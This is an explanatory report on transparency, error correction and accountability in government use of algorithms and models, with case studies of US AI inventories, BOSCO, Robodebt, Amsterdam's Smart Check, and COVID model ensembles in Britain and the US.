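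The United States has by far the longest list. Several laws and presidential instructions require federal agencies to report their uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The White House budget office published the 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, of which 1,818 had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

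Even the growth rate is uncertain. Global Government Forum reports a 105 per cent rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. Brookings probably counted late additions to the 2024 list.

The inventory is least complete for the 445 uses that agencies classified as high-impact. Agencies must publish information about testing, monitoring and appeals for these uses, but Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of this information.

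A change in definition has also made decision support less visible. In 2024 agencies had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, but they now have to flag it only if it is the principal basis for those outcomes. Of the uses Brookings could match between the two years, 32 were no longer flagged, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency can make this argument about almost any model if it keeps an official in the process.

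The trade publication FedScoop reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, has used such exemptions heavily and published an updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, judge that the department has not met even the administration's minimal standards. The Justice Department acknowledges that its own inventory is incomplete because legal restrictions prevent it from sharing some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

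### The BOSCO source code

A register entry describes a program, but outsiders need the code to check whether the description is true. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court considered outsiders' right to see the code in a case about BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. BOSCO applies fixed rules based on factors such as income and family size, and does not make predictions.

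Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public institutions, reported that BOSCO was rejecting some applicants who were entitled to the discount, and asked for its code in 2018. The national transparency council granted access to technical documents but not to the code, because of intellectual property rights. Two lower courts also refused access to the code.

The Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. It held that intellectual property does not automatically override the right to public information, especially when the state owns the program and uses it to decide on people's social rights. The judges also rejected the claim that disclosure would make the program too vulnerable to attack, and thought outside scrutiny could help improve it.

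The ruling would help less with a predictive model. BOSCO's rules are in its code, so a programmer with access to the code can compare them with the law. A machine learning model's code mainly shows how the model learns, and its behaviour depends on weights derived from the training data. An authority could publish all the code and still reveal little about why a family scored 0.81. Outsiders would also need the weights, or permission to submit invented claims and see how they score.

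### Burden, gaming, privacy and security

Publishing a model can create work for citizens without giving them more power. Cobbe and colleagues question why people should have to understand and evaluate the models used to judge them when they often have no real choice about being subject to the decision. A parent who has just lost her childcare benefit is unlikely to study a register. According to the Open Government Partnership, research for the British standard found that the public may not actively look for this information.

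The objection is right about individuals but weaker against registers as a whole, because their main readers are organisations such as Civio and the Public Law Project, which can use what they find on behalf of people who will never read an entry. Governments should not rely on charities to do all the checking, though. An auditor with a duty to examine high-risk models would examine them whether or not a charity had the money to do so.

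Authorities also fear that people will game a model once they know how it works. The Dutch government gave this reason for keeping SyRI's risk model secret. SyRI was a system that combined official data to flag people for possible fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

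The risk of gaming depends on the indicator. If an office announces that missing invoices raise the score, honest parents will send their invoices, which is what the office wants. If it announces that round sums raise the score, fraudsters will claim €803 instead of €800. An office can reasonably keep the second indicator from the public and show it to an auditor. Applicants can't change their nationality to improve a score, so fear of gaming is no reason to hide its use. Nor is it a reason to hide error rates or the name of the person who set the threshold.

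Privacy is a stronger reason for restraint. A decision record contains details of a family's income and suspected wrongdoing, and police or intelligence agencies may want it for other purposes. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encryption, limits on access and a log of everyone who opens a record. An office should also set a date for deleting each record, late enough to allow for appeals and audits. It can still publish totals if the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

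Officials can be justified in withholding a password or a known weakness for security reasons, but they often cite security much more broadly. Open Rights Group's *New report* of October 2026 accuses the British government of routinely citing national security to refuse requests about AI in the immigration system, or of blacking out so much that the documents are meaningless. An independent person with security clearance could check these refusals without making anything public.

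### Effects on trust and decisions

Researchers know more about whether people like transparency than about its effects. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the British government, found that when people thought the stakes were high, they cared more about receiving information before or during their contact with an algorithm. The study recorded opinions and did not test whether disclosure changed them.

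Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen ran such a test in two Dutch survey experiments published in 2023, one about a refused visa and the other about suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did. However, the participants were judging imaginary cases. Greater trust is also welcome only if it is justified, and a clear explanation of the Dutch scorecard ought to have reduced trust.

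In March 2026 Britain's Government Digital Service evaluated whether the official records improve public understanding and trust, but its *Working in the open* gives no results.

The evidence that disclosure changes decisions comes from individual cases. In August 2020 the Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners had learned how it worked and gone to court. Such cases show that disclosure can stop a harmful practice, but not how often it does, because records that nobody acts on go unnoticed. British public bodies are still publishing their records at different times, so researchers could compare early and late publishers on complaints, successful appeals and changes to the tools.

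## Getting errors back to the people who can fix them

An error in a model keeps harming people until someone who controls the faulty part learns about it. A benefits reviewer who sees that a program has counted a parent's income twice usually can't change the program, and the engineer who could change it may never open a claimant's file, so someone has to tell the engineer what the reviewer found.

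### Five steps and their owners

The authority has to detect an error, record it, report it to whoever controls the faulty part, change the model or the policy, and tell the people affected. The table shows one way to assign this work to the roles described earlier.

| Step | Owner | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Modeller | Collects complaints, overrides, appeal results and failed data checks in one place and looks for patterns |
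| Record | Assurer | Keeps the error log and closes an entry only after seeing the repair |
| Send on | Approver | Decides who must act, and by what date |
| Change | Software engineer for code and data, modeller for assumptions, commissioner for thresholds and policy | Makes the repair and tests it on the cases that went wrong |
| Tell | Deciding official | Contacts everyone whose result would have been different and reopens their cases |

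Deciding who should receive an error report takes judgement, because several people may be able to fix the same error. Suppose a welfare office flags honest families because one childcare agency sends its December invoices late. The engineer could make the program wait for the invoices, the modeller could drop the indicator that relies on them, and the commissioner could raise the threshold for flagging a family. If all three hear only that the model is wrong, each can reasonably expect another to act.

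The office can't rely on complaints to find everyone it should notify, because some families paid without complaining. If the engineer has saved the data and code version behind each run, she can run the old cases through the repaired program and list every family whose result changes.

The approver should also have the power to suspend the system under conditions the commissioner accepts before launch, because after launch, officials whose budget depends on the system have a motive to treat every bad month as an exception. The conditions could include a ruling that the method is unlawful, a failed data check, or a rate of successful appeals well above normal. During a suspension, officials would stop acting on the output, though the model could keep running while the modeller looks for the fault. Suspension works only if the office still has staff who can do the job without the model. In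 the case of a health ministry's projection, the ministry would withdraw it and tell the minister which decisions had relied on it.

### What appeals, outcomes and overrides leave out

Appeals help an agency find errors with little effort of its own, because claimants identify possible errors and a tribunal judges them independently. But appeals come only from people who know they can complain and have the time and confidence to do it. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high, so appeals reveal false alarms but very few misses.

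An office that investigates cases learns the truth only about those cases. The computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and her colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims and a threshold of 0.20, the office investigates the 1,000 claims that scored 0.40 and finds that 400 are false, as the model predicted. It never checks the other 9,000. If fraudsters learned to keep their scores down, so that 20 per cent of the 6,000 lowest-scoring claims were false instead of 5 per cent, the office's results would not show the change.

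| | Model is right about the low scores | Fraudsters have learned to score low |
|---|---|---|
| Claims investigated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims found | 400 | 400 |
| False claims missed among the 3,000 that scored 0.15 | 450 | 450 |
| False claims missed among the 6,000 that scored 0.05 | 300 | 1,200 |
| False claims in a random check of 200 that scored 0.05 | About 10 | About 40 |

Without the random check, the office's records are the same in both columns, although it misses 750 false claims in one and 1,650 in the other. Chance would change the last row by only a few claims, so checking 200 files is enough to tell the two situations apart. If the model is right, the check bothers 190 honest families to find ten false claims, so it should be a simple request for a document. If the office skips the check and retrains the model on its own investigations, the new model will learn nothing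 about the fraud that the old one missed.

When a court detains someone after a bail hearing, no one can observe what that person would have done if released. If a model wrongly marked them as dangerous, the error doesn't show up. A court can't release people at random to find out when it fears they will be violent. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can compare lenient judges with strict ones, because lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would have detained. This still reveals nothing about people whom every judge would detain.

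From a log of overrides, the modeller can see where officials disagreed with the model, but not whether they did so out of knowledge or prejudice. Patterns in the log help a little. The modeller should examine an indicator if many reviewers reject it and mention the same late invoices, and a manager should look into any reviewer who clears Dutch families far more readily than foreign ones with similar files. To find out more, the office has to follow up a random sample of cases, including both overrides and cases where the reviewer agreed with the model.

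### Forecasts that change what they predict

Hospitals can check a forecast of occupied beds against their patient counts within weeks, but the comparison can mislead if officials acted on the forecast in the meantime. Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 occupied beds, the minister closes restaurants, and only 600 beds fill. The forecast was 400 too high, but it may have been exactly right about what would have happened with the restaurants open. In that case, a modeller who lowered the model's transmission rate to match the 600 beds would underestimate the next wave.

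Predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. In Allegheny County, a high score for the risk of removal from home made an investigation more likely, and an investigation can end in removal.

This problem is smaller for forecasts of the next week or so, because people already infected will account for most of the new patients whatever the minister does. For a longer forecast, the modeller can rerun the saved model with the measures the government actually took, change nothing else, and see whether it gives about 600 beds.

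Scenarios are harder to score, because governments usually carry out at most one of them. In September 2020, modellers working for the Australian state of Victoria compared lifting restrictions on the 14th with waiting until the 28th. They kept 1,000 simulated epidemics that resembled the real one so far and ran them forward under both policies (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023, *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021*). They found that waiting could more than halve the risk of a resurgence. The government waited, and cases kept falling.

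Nobody can know whether cases would have risen if Victoria had reopened on the 14th. Even for the scenario that came true, the test was weak, because the forecast was a probability and there was only one outcome to compare it with. In June 2021 the state ended another lockdown with a mixture of measures that matched none of the modelled options exactly. The modellers could still check their assumptions, such as how much people would reduce their contacts.

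### Reviewing the data before the forecast

Some errors in forecasts begin in the data. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which gathers public health data for officials, modellers and journalists, recorded large spikes in reported cases while cases were falling. The spikes were faults in the data, and several forecasts reproduced them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) explains how the group looks for such faults among up to five million data points a day.

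The group first tried automatic alerts for figures that crossed a set limit, and got tens of thousands a day. Reviewers couldn't tell whether a quiet day meant that little was happening or that someone had set the limits badly. They gave up on the alerts and searched the charts by hand, guided partly by the news, and missed important events in smaller regions.

The new system ranks data points by how far they depart from what the group expects. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month trial, they worked 54 times as fast as with the alert-based approach. The project had only three reviewers, and the system's designers ran the trial themselves, although they registered their plan in advance.

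A person verifies everything the system reports, both because the group worried about liability and because reviewers know things that aren't in the data. A jump in hospital admissions may reflect an outbreak or a new rule about which patients hospitals must report. A reviewer who has heard about the rule can tell at once, whereas a model might need several days to adapt.

The group also has a working process for reporting problems to the people who can fix them. Its design rules require the computer scientists to base changes to the ranking method on what reviewers and engineers report. Public Health England had no equivalent reviewers when its spreadsheets were losing thousands of positive tests. But a reviewer who spots a wrong figure can't correct it at its source. The health department that sent the figure has to do that, and forecasters who have already used it need to be told.

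### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, many people in Australia detected the same error in a government scheme, but the government kept making it. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, ran the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments. The lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was "not technically an AI system". It used no machine learning and estimated people's debts with a simple rule called income averaging.

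The department took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose a student receives a benefit for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported none. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, averaging produces a debt of 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 400), or A$3,900, even though she owes nothing.

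The rule is accurate only for people who earn about the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to do so. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. The tribunal heard these appeals in private and did not publish its decisions. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found 431 cases in which the department's use of averaging meant the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate. In another 114 the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant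 law. The department did not follow Carney's rulings or appeal against them. An appeal would have moved the argument to a level where decisions were public.

An appeals trigger would have gone off early. In the year to March 2017, the tribunal set aside 960 of 2,699 welfare debt decisions, or 36 per cent, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). Most of these decisions were probably too early to involve Robodebt, so they are a fair measure of the normal rate. At that rate, about 18 of every 50 appeals would succeed, and chance would produce 29 or more in only about one in a thousand batches of 50. The tribunal rejected averaging in 79 per cent of the 545 cases that the inquiry counted, or about 40 in every 50.

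These 545 rulings also show how few people appeal. The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so there was about one ruling for every 900 victims.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme. She said staff could not read all of the roughly 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). That is fair, but a clerk who counted the results by type of debt would have found the pattern without reading every decision.

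The government was also slow to act on warnings from lawyers. An article Carney published in 2018 helped prompt the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to consult an outside law firm. That August, the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. The government received more advice in 2019 and waited another eight months before winding the scheme back in November, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). When one woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department recalculated it from her actual income, which avoided a ruling on averaging. Craig Storen, a former general manager, told the inquiry that the department still considered the method valid. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, asked why, in that case, the department had not defended it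 in court.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a federal judge's later remark that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing against its decisions. An authority that loses on a point of law may think the tribunal is wrong, but it should have to either appeal by a fixed date or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position.

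### Who answered for Robodebt

The inquiry, a royal commission, reported in July 2023. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, fell short of her obligations, according to the Goulburn Post. It criticised Alan Tudge, a former minister, for using the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. It also found that Christian Porter, another former minister, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had on the scheme's basis in legislation. The commission found that Scott Morrison, minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about the proposal.

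Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for the cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because key admissions they had made were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

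The same body found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not acted corruptly. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison said that this cleared him of misleading the cabinet. The investigation considered only whether there was corruption in particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, not whether the four had done their jobs well. A separate inquiry by the public service commissioner found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left.

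Taxpayers again paid most of the cost. A settlement of A$475 million came on top of A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts and A$112 million in earlier compensation, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law on how the tax and benefit systems treat the new payments. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports a plan to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests.

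Much of the feedback was blocked by failures that involved no corruption, such as an official not reading a ruling or a department leaving advice in draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people specific duties to address such failures. Social Services should bring every significant tribunal decision to the attention of its most senior official. Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, officials should either have it finalised or record why not. Frontline staff should have a way to report problems that managers must review, and department heads should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

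In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, some only in principle. The new tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024, must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. The anti-corruption body says the government has also made the recommended changes to the budget process and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman.

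Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The royal commission wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework and a body that could audit the systems. Three years later, in July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* still listed the framework as something to develop. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September. It would require risk assessments, explanations, a public register and a way for people to override high-risk systems, and would let the Ombudsman audit them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Parliament has not passed it. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to privacy law is due to require agencies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially assist.

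An explanation of averaging would have helped some people appeal sooner. But the tribunal already understood the method, and its rulings had no effect on the scheme. The duties to publish rulings and finish legal advice would therefore probably have done more to end Robodebt early than a register or an override button. An audit by the Ombudsman would help if he could obtain documents himself, since in 2017 he relied on what officials told him.

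### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tested and then abandoned Smart Check, a fraud-detection model meant to choose which new welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. In 2025, reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a detailed history of the project, based on access the city gave them.

The modellers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality or gender. They still compared its errors across groups, and in the first tests it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, because other facts in a file can indicate nationality. They then reweighted the past cases used in training, and the gap almost disappeared.

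The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications for about three months in 2023 and measured its bias again. The bias had returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, although the city had hoped for fewer investigations, and it was little better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

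Without the second measurement, the city would have put the model into full use believing, from its tests before launch, that it had removed the bias. The results may have changed because the new applicants differed from the people in the old files. But with only 1,600 applications, the number of wrongly flagged people in each group was small, so chance may explain part of the change. The city also could learn little about missed fraud from the pilot, because nobody investigated most of the applications that neither the model nor a caseworker had flagged.

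Amsterdam had advantages that the Australian departments lacked. The pilot was small and had an end date, and the results went to politicians who could stop it. They had not yet counted on the savings or sent demands to half a million people, so they had little to lose by admitting failure. Caseworkers went back to choosing files without the model, and the city could measure their wrongful flags the same way it measured the model's.

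## When the recommendation comes from several models

Weather forecasters and climate scientists have long relied on ensembles, which combine or compare the outputs of several models. During the pandemic, British and American health agencies published combined results every week. Modellers who face a new disease choose different data and assumptions, and nobody can tell beforehand whose choices will turn out best. With an ensemble, an authority does not have to depend on a single modeller's choices. But someone then has to turn several answers into one, and a bad choice at that step may not be any modeller's fault.

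### Methods of combination

Suppose three models put the chance that patients will exceed hospital capacity next month at 2, 30 and 70 per cent. The ministry acts above 25 per cent, which by the threshold rule means that it considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. The simplest method is to average the probabilities:

p = Σ w_i p_i,

where p_i is the probability from model i, w_i is the weight that model receives, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give 34 per cent, so the ministry acts. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 + 9 + 14 = 24 per cent, so it does not. The models and the threshold are the same in both cases, so the weights decided the matter.

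Someone who has seen the three results and knows the threshold can find weights to justify either decision. The modeller can guard against this by calculating how far the weights would have to change to reverse the decision. If the two models with the higher results get equal weight, the ministry acts unless the lowest gets more than 52 per cent of the total weight. If all three results had been above 25 per cent, the ministry would have acted whatever the weights.

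Past accuracy is an obvious basis for the weights. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) tried this on 22 models of Covid deaths, using a method researchers normally use to check the judgement of human experts. But a model's accuracy on one variant of a virus may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. Equal weights don't require a record of accuracy, but they are also a choice, because they count a hastily built model as much as a well-tested one.

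Most models produce a range of possible figures, and a ministry can average those ranges in more than one way. Suppose one model predicts 80 to 120 patients, another predicts 280 to 320, and the hospital has 250 beds. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50 per cent chance of running out of beds. The ministry could instead average the matching levels of each range, known as quantiles: the lowest with the lowest, the middle with the middle and the highest with the highest. This gives 180 to 220 patients and no chance of running out, although neither model predicts a number in that range. Health agencies have used both methods, and few ministers would think to ask which one produced the figure they were given.

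The median is the middle value, which is 30 per cent in the example. It would still be 30 per cent if the highest estimate rose from 70 to 99. This keeps one extreme estimate from distorting the median, but it also means the median wouldn't reflect a justified warning from a single model.

An authority can also combine the models' rankings of policies instead of their numerical projections. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* ranks the possible policies under each model and uses an electoral voting rule to pick the winner. In two outbreak examples, every voting rule chose the same policy as a ranking by average projection. Adding biased models made the ranking less robust, while adding models that were only noisy had little effect. If this holds more widely, the choice of models matters more than the choice of voting rule. The remaining method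 is for a committee to discuss the models' results and agree on a statement.

### Models that share data or code

Equal weights make most sense when the models are independent. If the models that gave 30 and 70 per cent are two versions of one program, the ministry might give that program half the weight and the remaining model the other half, which yields 26 per cent, barely enough to act. If instead the team behind the lowest estimate submits two more versions with the same answer, and every version counts equally, the average falls to 21 per cent, even though the extra versions add no new information.

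| How the ministry combines the models | Chance of exceeding capacity | Does it act above 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 34% | Yes |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 24% | No |
| Median | 30% | Yes |
| Two higher models share one program and split its weight | 26% | Yes |
| Two copies of the lowest model join, and all five count equally | 21% | No |

Sharing also removes much of the accuracy that an ensemble should bring. Suppose the models' errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of an equal average of n models then has variance

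σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Averaging three models whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the typical error to 58 per cent of a single model's. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 93 per cent. With 17 models, the typical error falls to 24 per cent if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 90 per cent if ρ is 0.8. An official who hears that 17 models agree should therefore ask what they have in common.

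Sometimes all the models omit the same thing. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 2 December 2021* (2021) warned that its projections did not consider the possible impact of Omicron, which had just reached Britain. Weighting the models differently could not have corrected this, because none of the projections allowed for the new variant. Officials could, however, see from the warning that the combined range left Omicron out.

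### Consensus in Britain

SPI-M-O, the committee behind the Omicron scenarios, mostly combined its models' results through discussion. Its chairs and secretariat decided against combining models numerically except for medium-term projections and the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) explains that the committee wanted at least two independent analyses of each policy question. Members reviewed one another's work before the committee agreed on a statement.

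A committee, unlike a formula, can notice that a model addresses the wrong question. But nobody outside the committee can recalculate its conclusion or find out how much weight each model received. Many of SPI-M-O's members had also written papers together and often used overlapping data. The committee sensibly encouraged them to develop their own approaches to avoid groupthink, but this could not make their data independent.

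A consensus can also be wrong. On 16 March 2020 the prime minister, citing SAGE, said that cases could double every five or six days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) used early case counts from several European countries to estimate that cases had doubled about every three days before governments imposed strong restrictions. It also found that a new measure took about nine days to show up in the case counts. In that time, cases grow eightfold if they double every three days, but less than threefold if they double every six.

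British case counts at the time fitted the shorter figure. The BBC reported that key advisers later admitted they had underestimated the speed of transmission. An average of the two estimates would also have understated the speed of growth. Ministers needed to know that the epidemic might be growing twice as fast, and what would follow if it was.

The Government Office for Science told the pandemic inquiry that some of the evidence reflected a misunderstanding of what "consensus" meant. It said SAGE's task was to distil the current state of scientific knowledge into a form that decision-makers could use. A consensus statement under that definition can include a disagreement, but readers depend on the drafters to report it.

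*Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the weekly process for producing a combined estimate of R. Modellers submitted their estimates, and a government team combined them with equal weights. Modellers and officials met to discuss the result and could leave a model out, but only if it had a clear error or behaved in a way that made no epidemiological sense. A review group at the UK Health Security Agency then approved and published the figure. Leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero, and the meeting could do this after seeing the model's estimate, so the reasons for each exclusion should be recorded.

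An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. On 29 September 2021, the models that used case counts gave a combined range of 0.98 to 1.15, while those that used hospital data gave 0.80 to 0.93. Manley and colleagues reweighted the ensemble so that each kind of data counted equally, and the overall result hardly changed. But a minister who saw only the overall result would not have known that case counts suggested the epidemic might be growing while hospital data suggested it was shrinking. Schools had just gone back, and hospital data can miss infections among the young, so a minister who knew about the split could have asked whether the virus was spreading in classrooms.

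Nobody can observe R directly, so nobody could score these estimates. Projections of hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths are easier to check. In *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) compared the British projections with what happened between November 2021 and December 2022. For admissions, only one model had a better median score than the combined projection, and none beat it consistently. The models with the narrowest ranges captured the true figure least often, so officials would have been wrong to prefer a model because its range was narrow.

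The combination did worst around the peaks and troughs of the epidemic, when a minister most needs to know what will happen next. Every model tended to predict too many admissions, especially near the peaks, and averaging can't cancel errors in the same direction. The projections assumed that policy would not change, so they were not strictly forecasts, but England had almost no legal restrictions in this period.

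The government published only the combined projections, although policymakers saw the individual ones and discussed them every week. Manley and colleagues advise making both available in future. They also admit they could not track every change the academic teams made to their models. A later inquiry might therefore find the combined projection for a given week but not be able to establish exactly which version of each model contributed to it.

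### The US Forecast Hub

The American system relied more on a fixed rule. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted forecasts in a standard format, and the Hub combined all the forecasts that met its requirements. For deaths, it took the mean of each quantile across the forecasts until July 2020, and the median after that.

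*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* compares 28 models over 79 weeks, including the ensemble and a simple baseline that predicted last week's number of deaths would continue. On average, the ensemble had 39 per cent less error than the baseline, and the best individual model had 37 per cent less. But nobody could have known in April 2020 which individual model would be best, and only the ensemble beat the baseline in every state and territory.

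The ensemble ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, which no other model did. It also made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Some team could therefore nearly always say afterwards that it had been closer to the truth, but that is weak evidence that the CDC should have listened to that team beforehand. The Hub also tried more complicated ways of combining the models, which were slightly more accurate but varied more in performance.

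The ensemble tended to forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. Its case forecasts were much less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million of the forecasts that teams had submitted. A 95 per cent range should contain the true figure 95 times in 100, but in November 2020, as a winter wave began, the ensemble's ranges for the states and territories contained it less than half the time, even when forecasting only one week ahead.

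The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because of further failures. In the last set it posted, the true figure fell outside the predicted range in most places at every forecast horizon. The CDC was right to stop, but the problem had already appeared a year earlier. If a rule had withdrawn the forecasts whenever the share of true figures within the predicted range fell below a set level, the agency would not have had to decide during a surge.

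The Hub kept a good public record. By May 2022 its archive held more than 6,600 forecast files from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams that corrected a forecast after the deadline had to state publicly that they were fixing a mistake in their code and had used no later data. But teams could use any code or information to make their forecasts, so it is easier to tell from the archive which model was wrong than why.

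### Two rounds and a discussion

Models in an ensemble disagree partly because modellers understand the question differently. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, tested a process for separating these differences in interpretation from real scientific disagreement. Sixteen groups with 17 models considered when an imaginary American county of 100,000 people should reopen nonessential workplaces. The options were immediately, on 15 May 2020; two weeks after cases peaked; when cases had fallen to 5 per cent of the peak; or not before 15 November.

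Each group submitted projections for every choice. The organisers showed everyone the results without names, so that nobody would defer to a famous team, and an independent facilitator led a discussion. The groups then revised their models and submitted again. The organisers averaged the probabilities, giving each group equal weight. Only one group had two models, and the organisers split its weight between them.

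The discussion exposed basic misunderstandings. Workplaces that stay shut from 15 May to 15 November are shut for 184 days, but the first-round answers varied widely because some groups had started counting earlier. In the second round, every group agreed. The third choice originally required cases to fall to 1 per cent of the peak, which never happened in several models, so the organisers changed it. If a ministry had averaged the first-round answers, its figure would have mixed the groups' disagreement about the virus with their different interpretations of "closed".

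The models ranked the four choices in much the same order, but their estimates of the number of infections differed greatly. How the models were weighted would therefore hardly have mattered to a county that only wanted to limit illness, but it would have mattered a great deal to a hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare.

The combined range was also more informative than its median. Keeping workplaces closed and reopening them two weeks after the peak had similar medians for hospital demand on the busiest day. But the chance of needing more than 200 beds was 11 per cent if workplaces stayed closed and 34 per cent if they reopened. In a county with 200 beds and the 25 per cent threshold from the first example, only the 34 per cent chance would have prompted action.

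Shea and colleagues compared the projections with 84 real counties that had kept similar restrictions. The median number of deaths in those counties was 48, compared with a projected 73. The middle half of the counties had between 27 and 71 deaths, compared with a projected 12 to 228. The projections were therefore compatible with events, but such a wide range is hard to contradict. The comparison also covers only the choice to stay closed.

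Final results came in July, two months after the imaginary county had to choose. The process can go faster. A later American project produced successive sets of Omicron scenarios just over two weeks apart. Lack of funding is a harder problem. The groups were mostly unfunded volunteers, and one estimated that it had spent 1,000 hours on the work. An authority can't reasonably impose strict duties to test and document work on people it does not pay.

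Anonymity made the discussion fairer, but the published data are also anonymous, so outsiders cannot link a projection to the team that made it. For a real decision, the organiser could withhold the teams' names during the discussion and release them once the official has decided.

### What modellers and officials said afterwards

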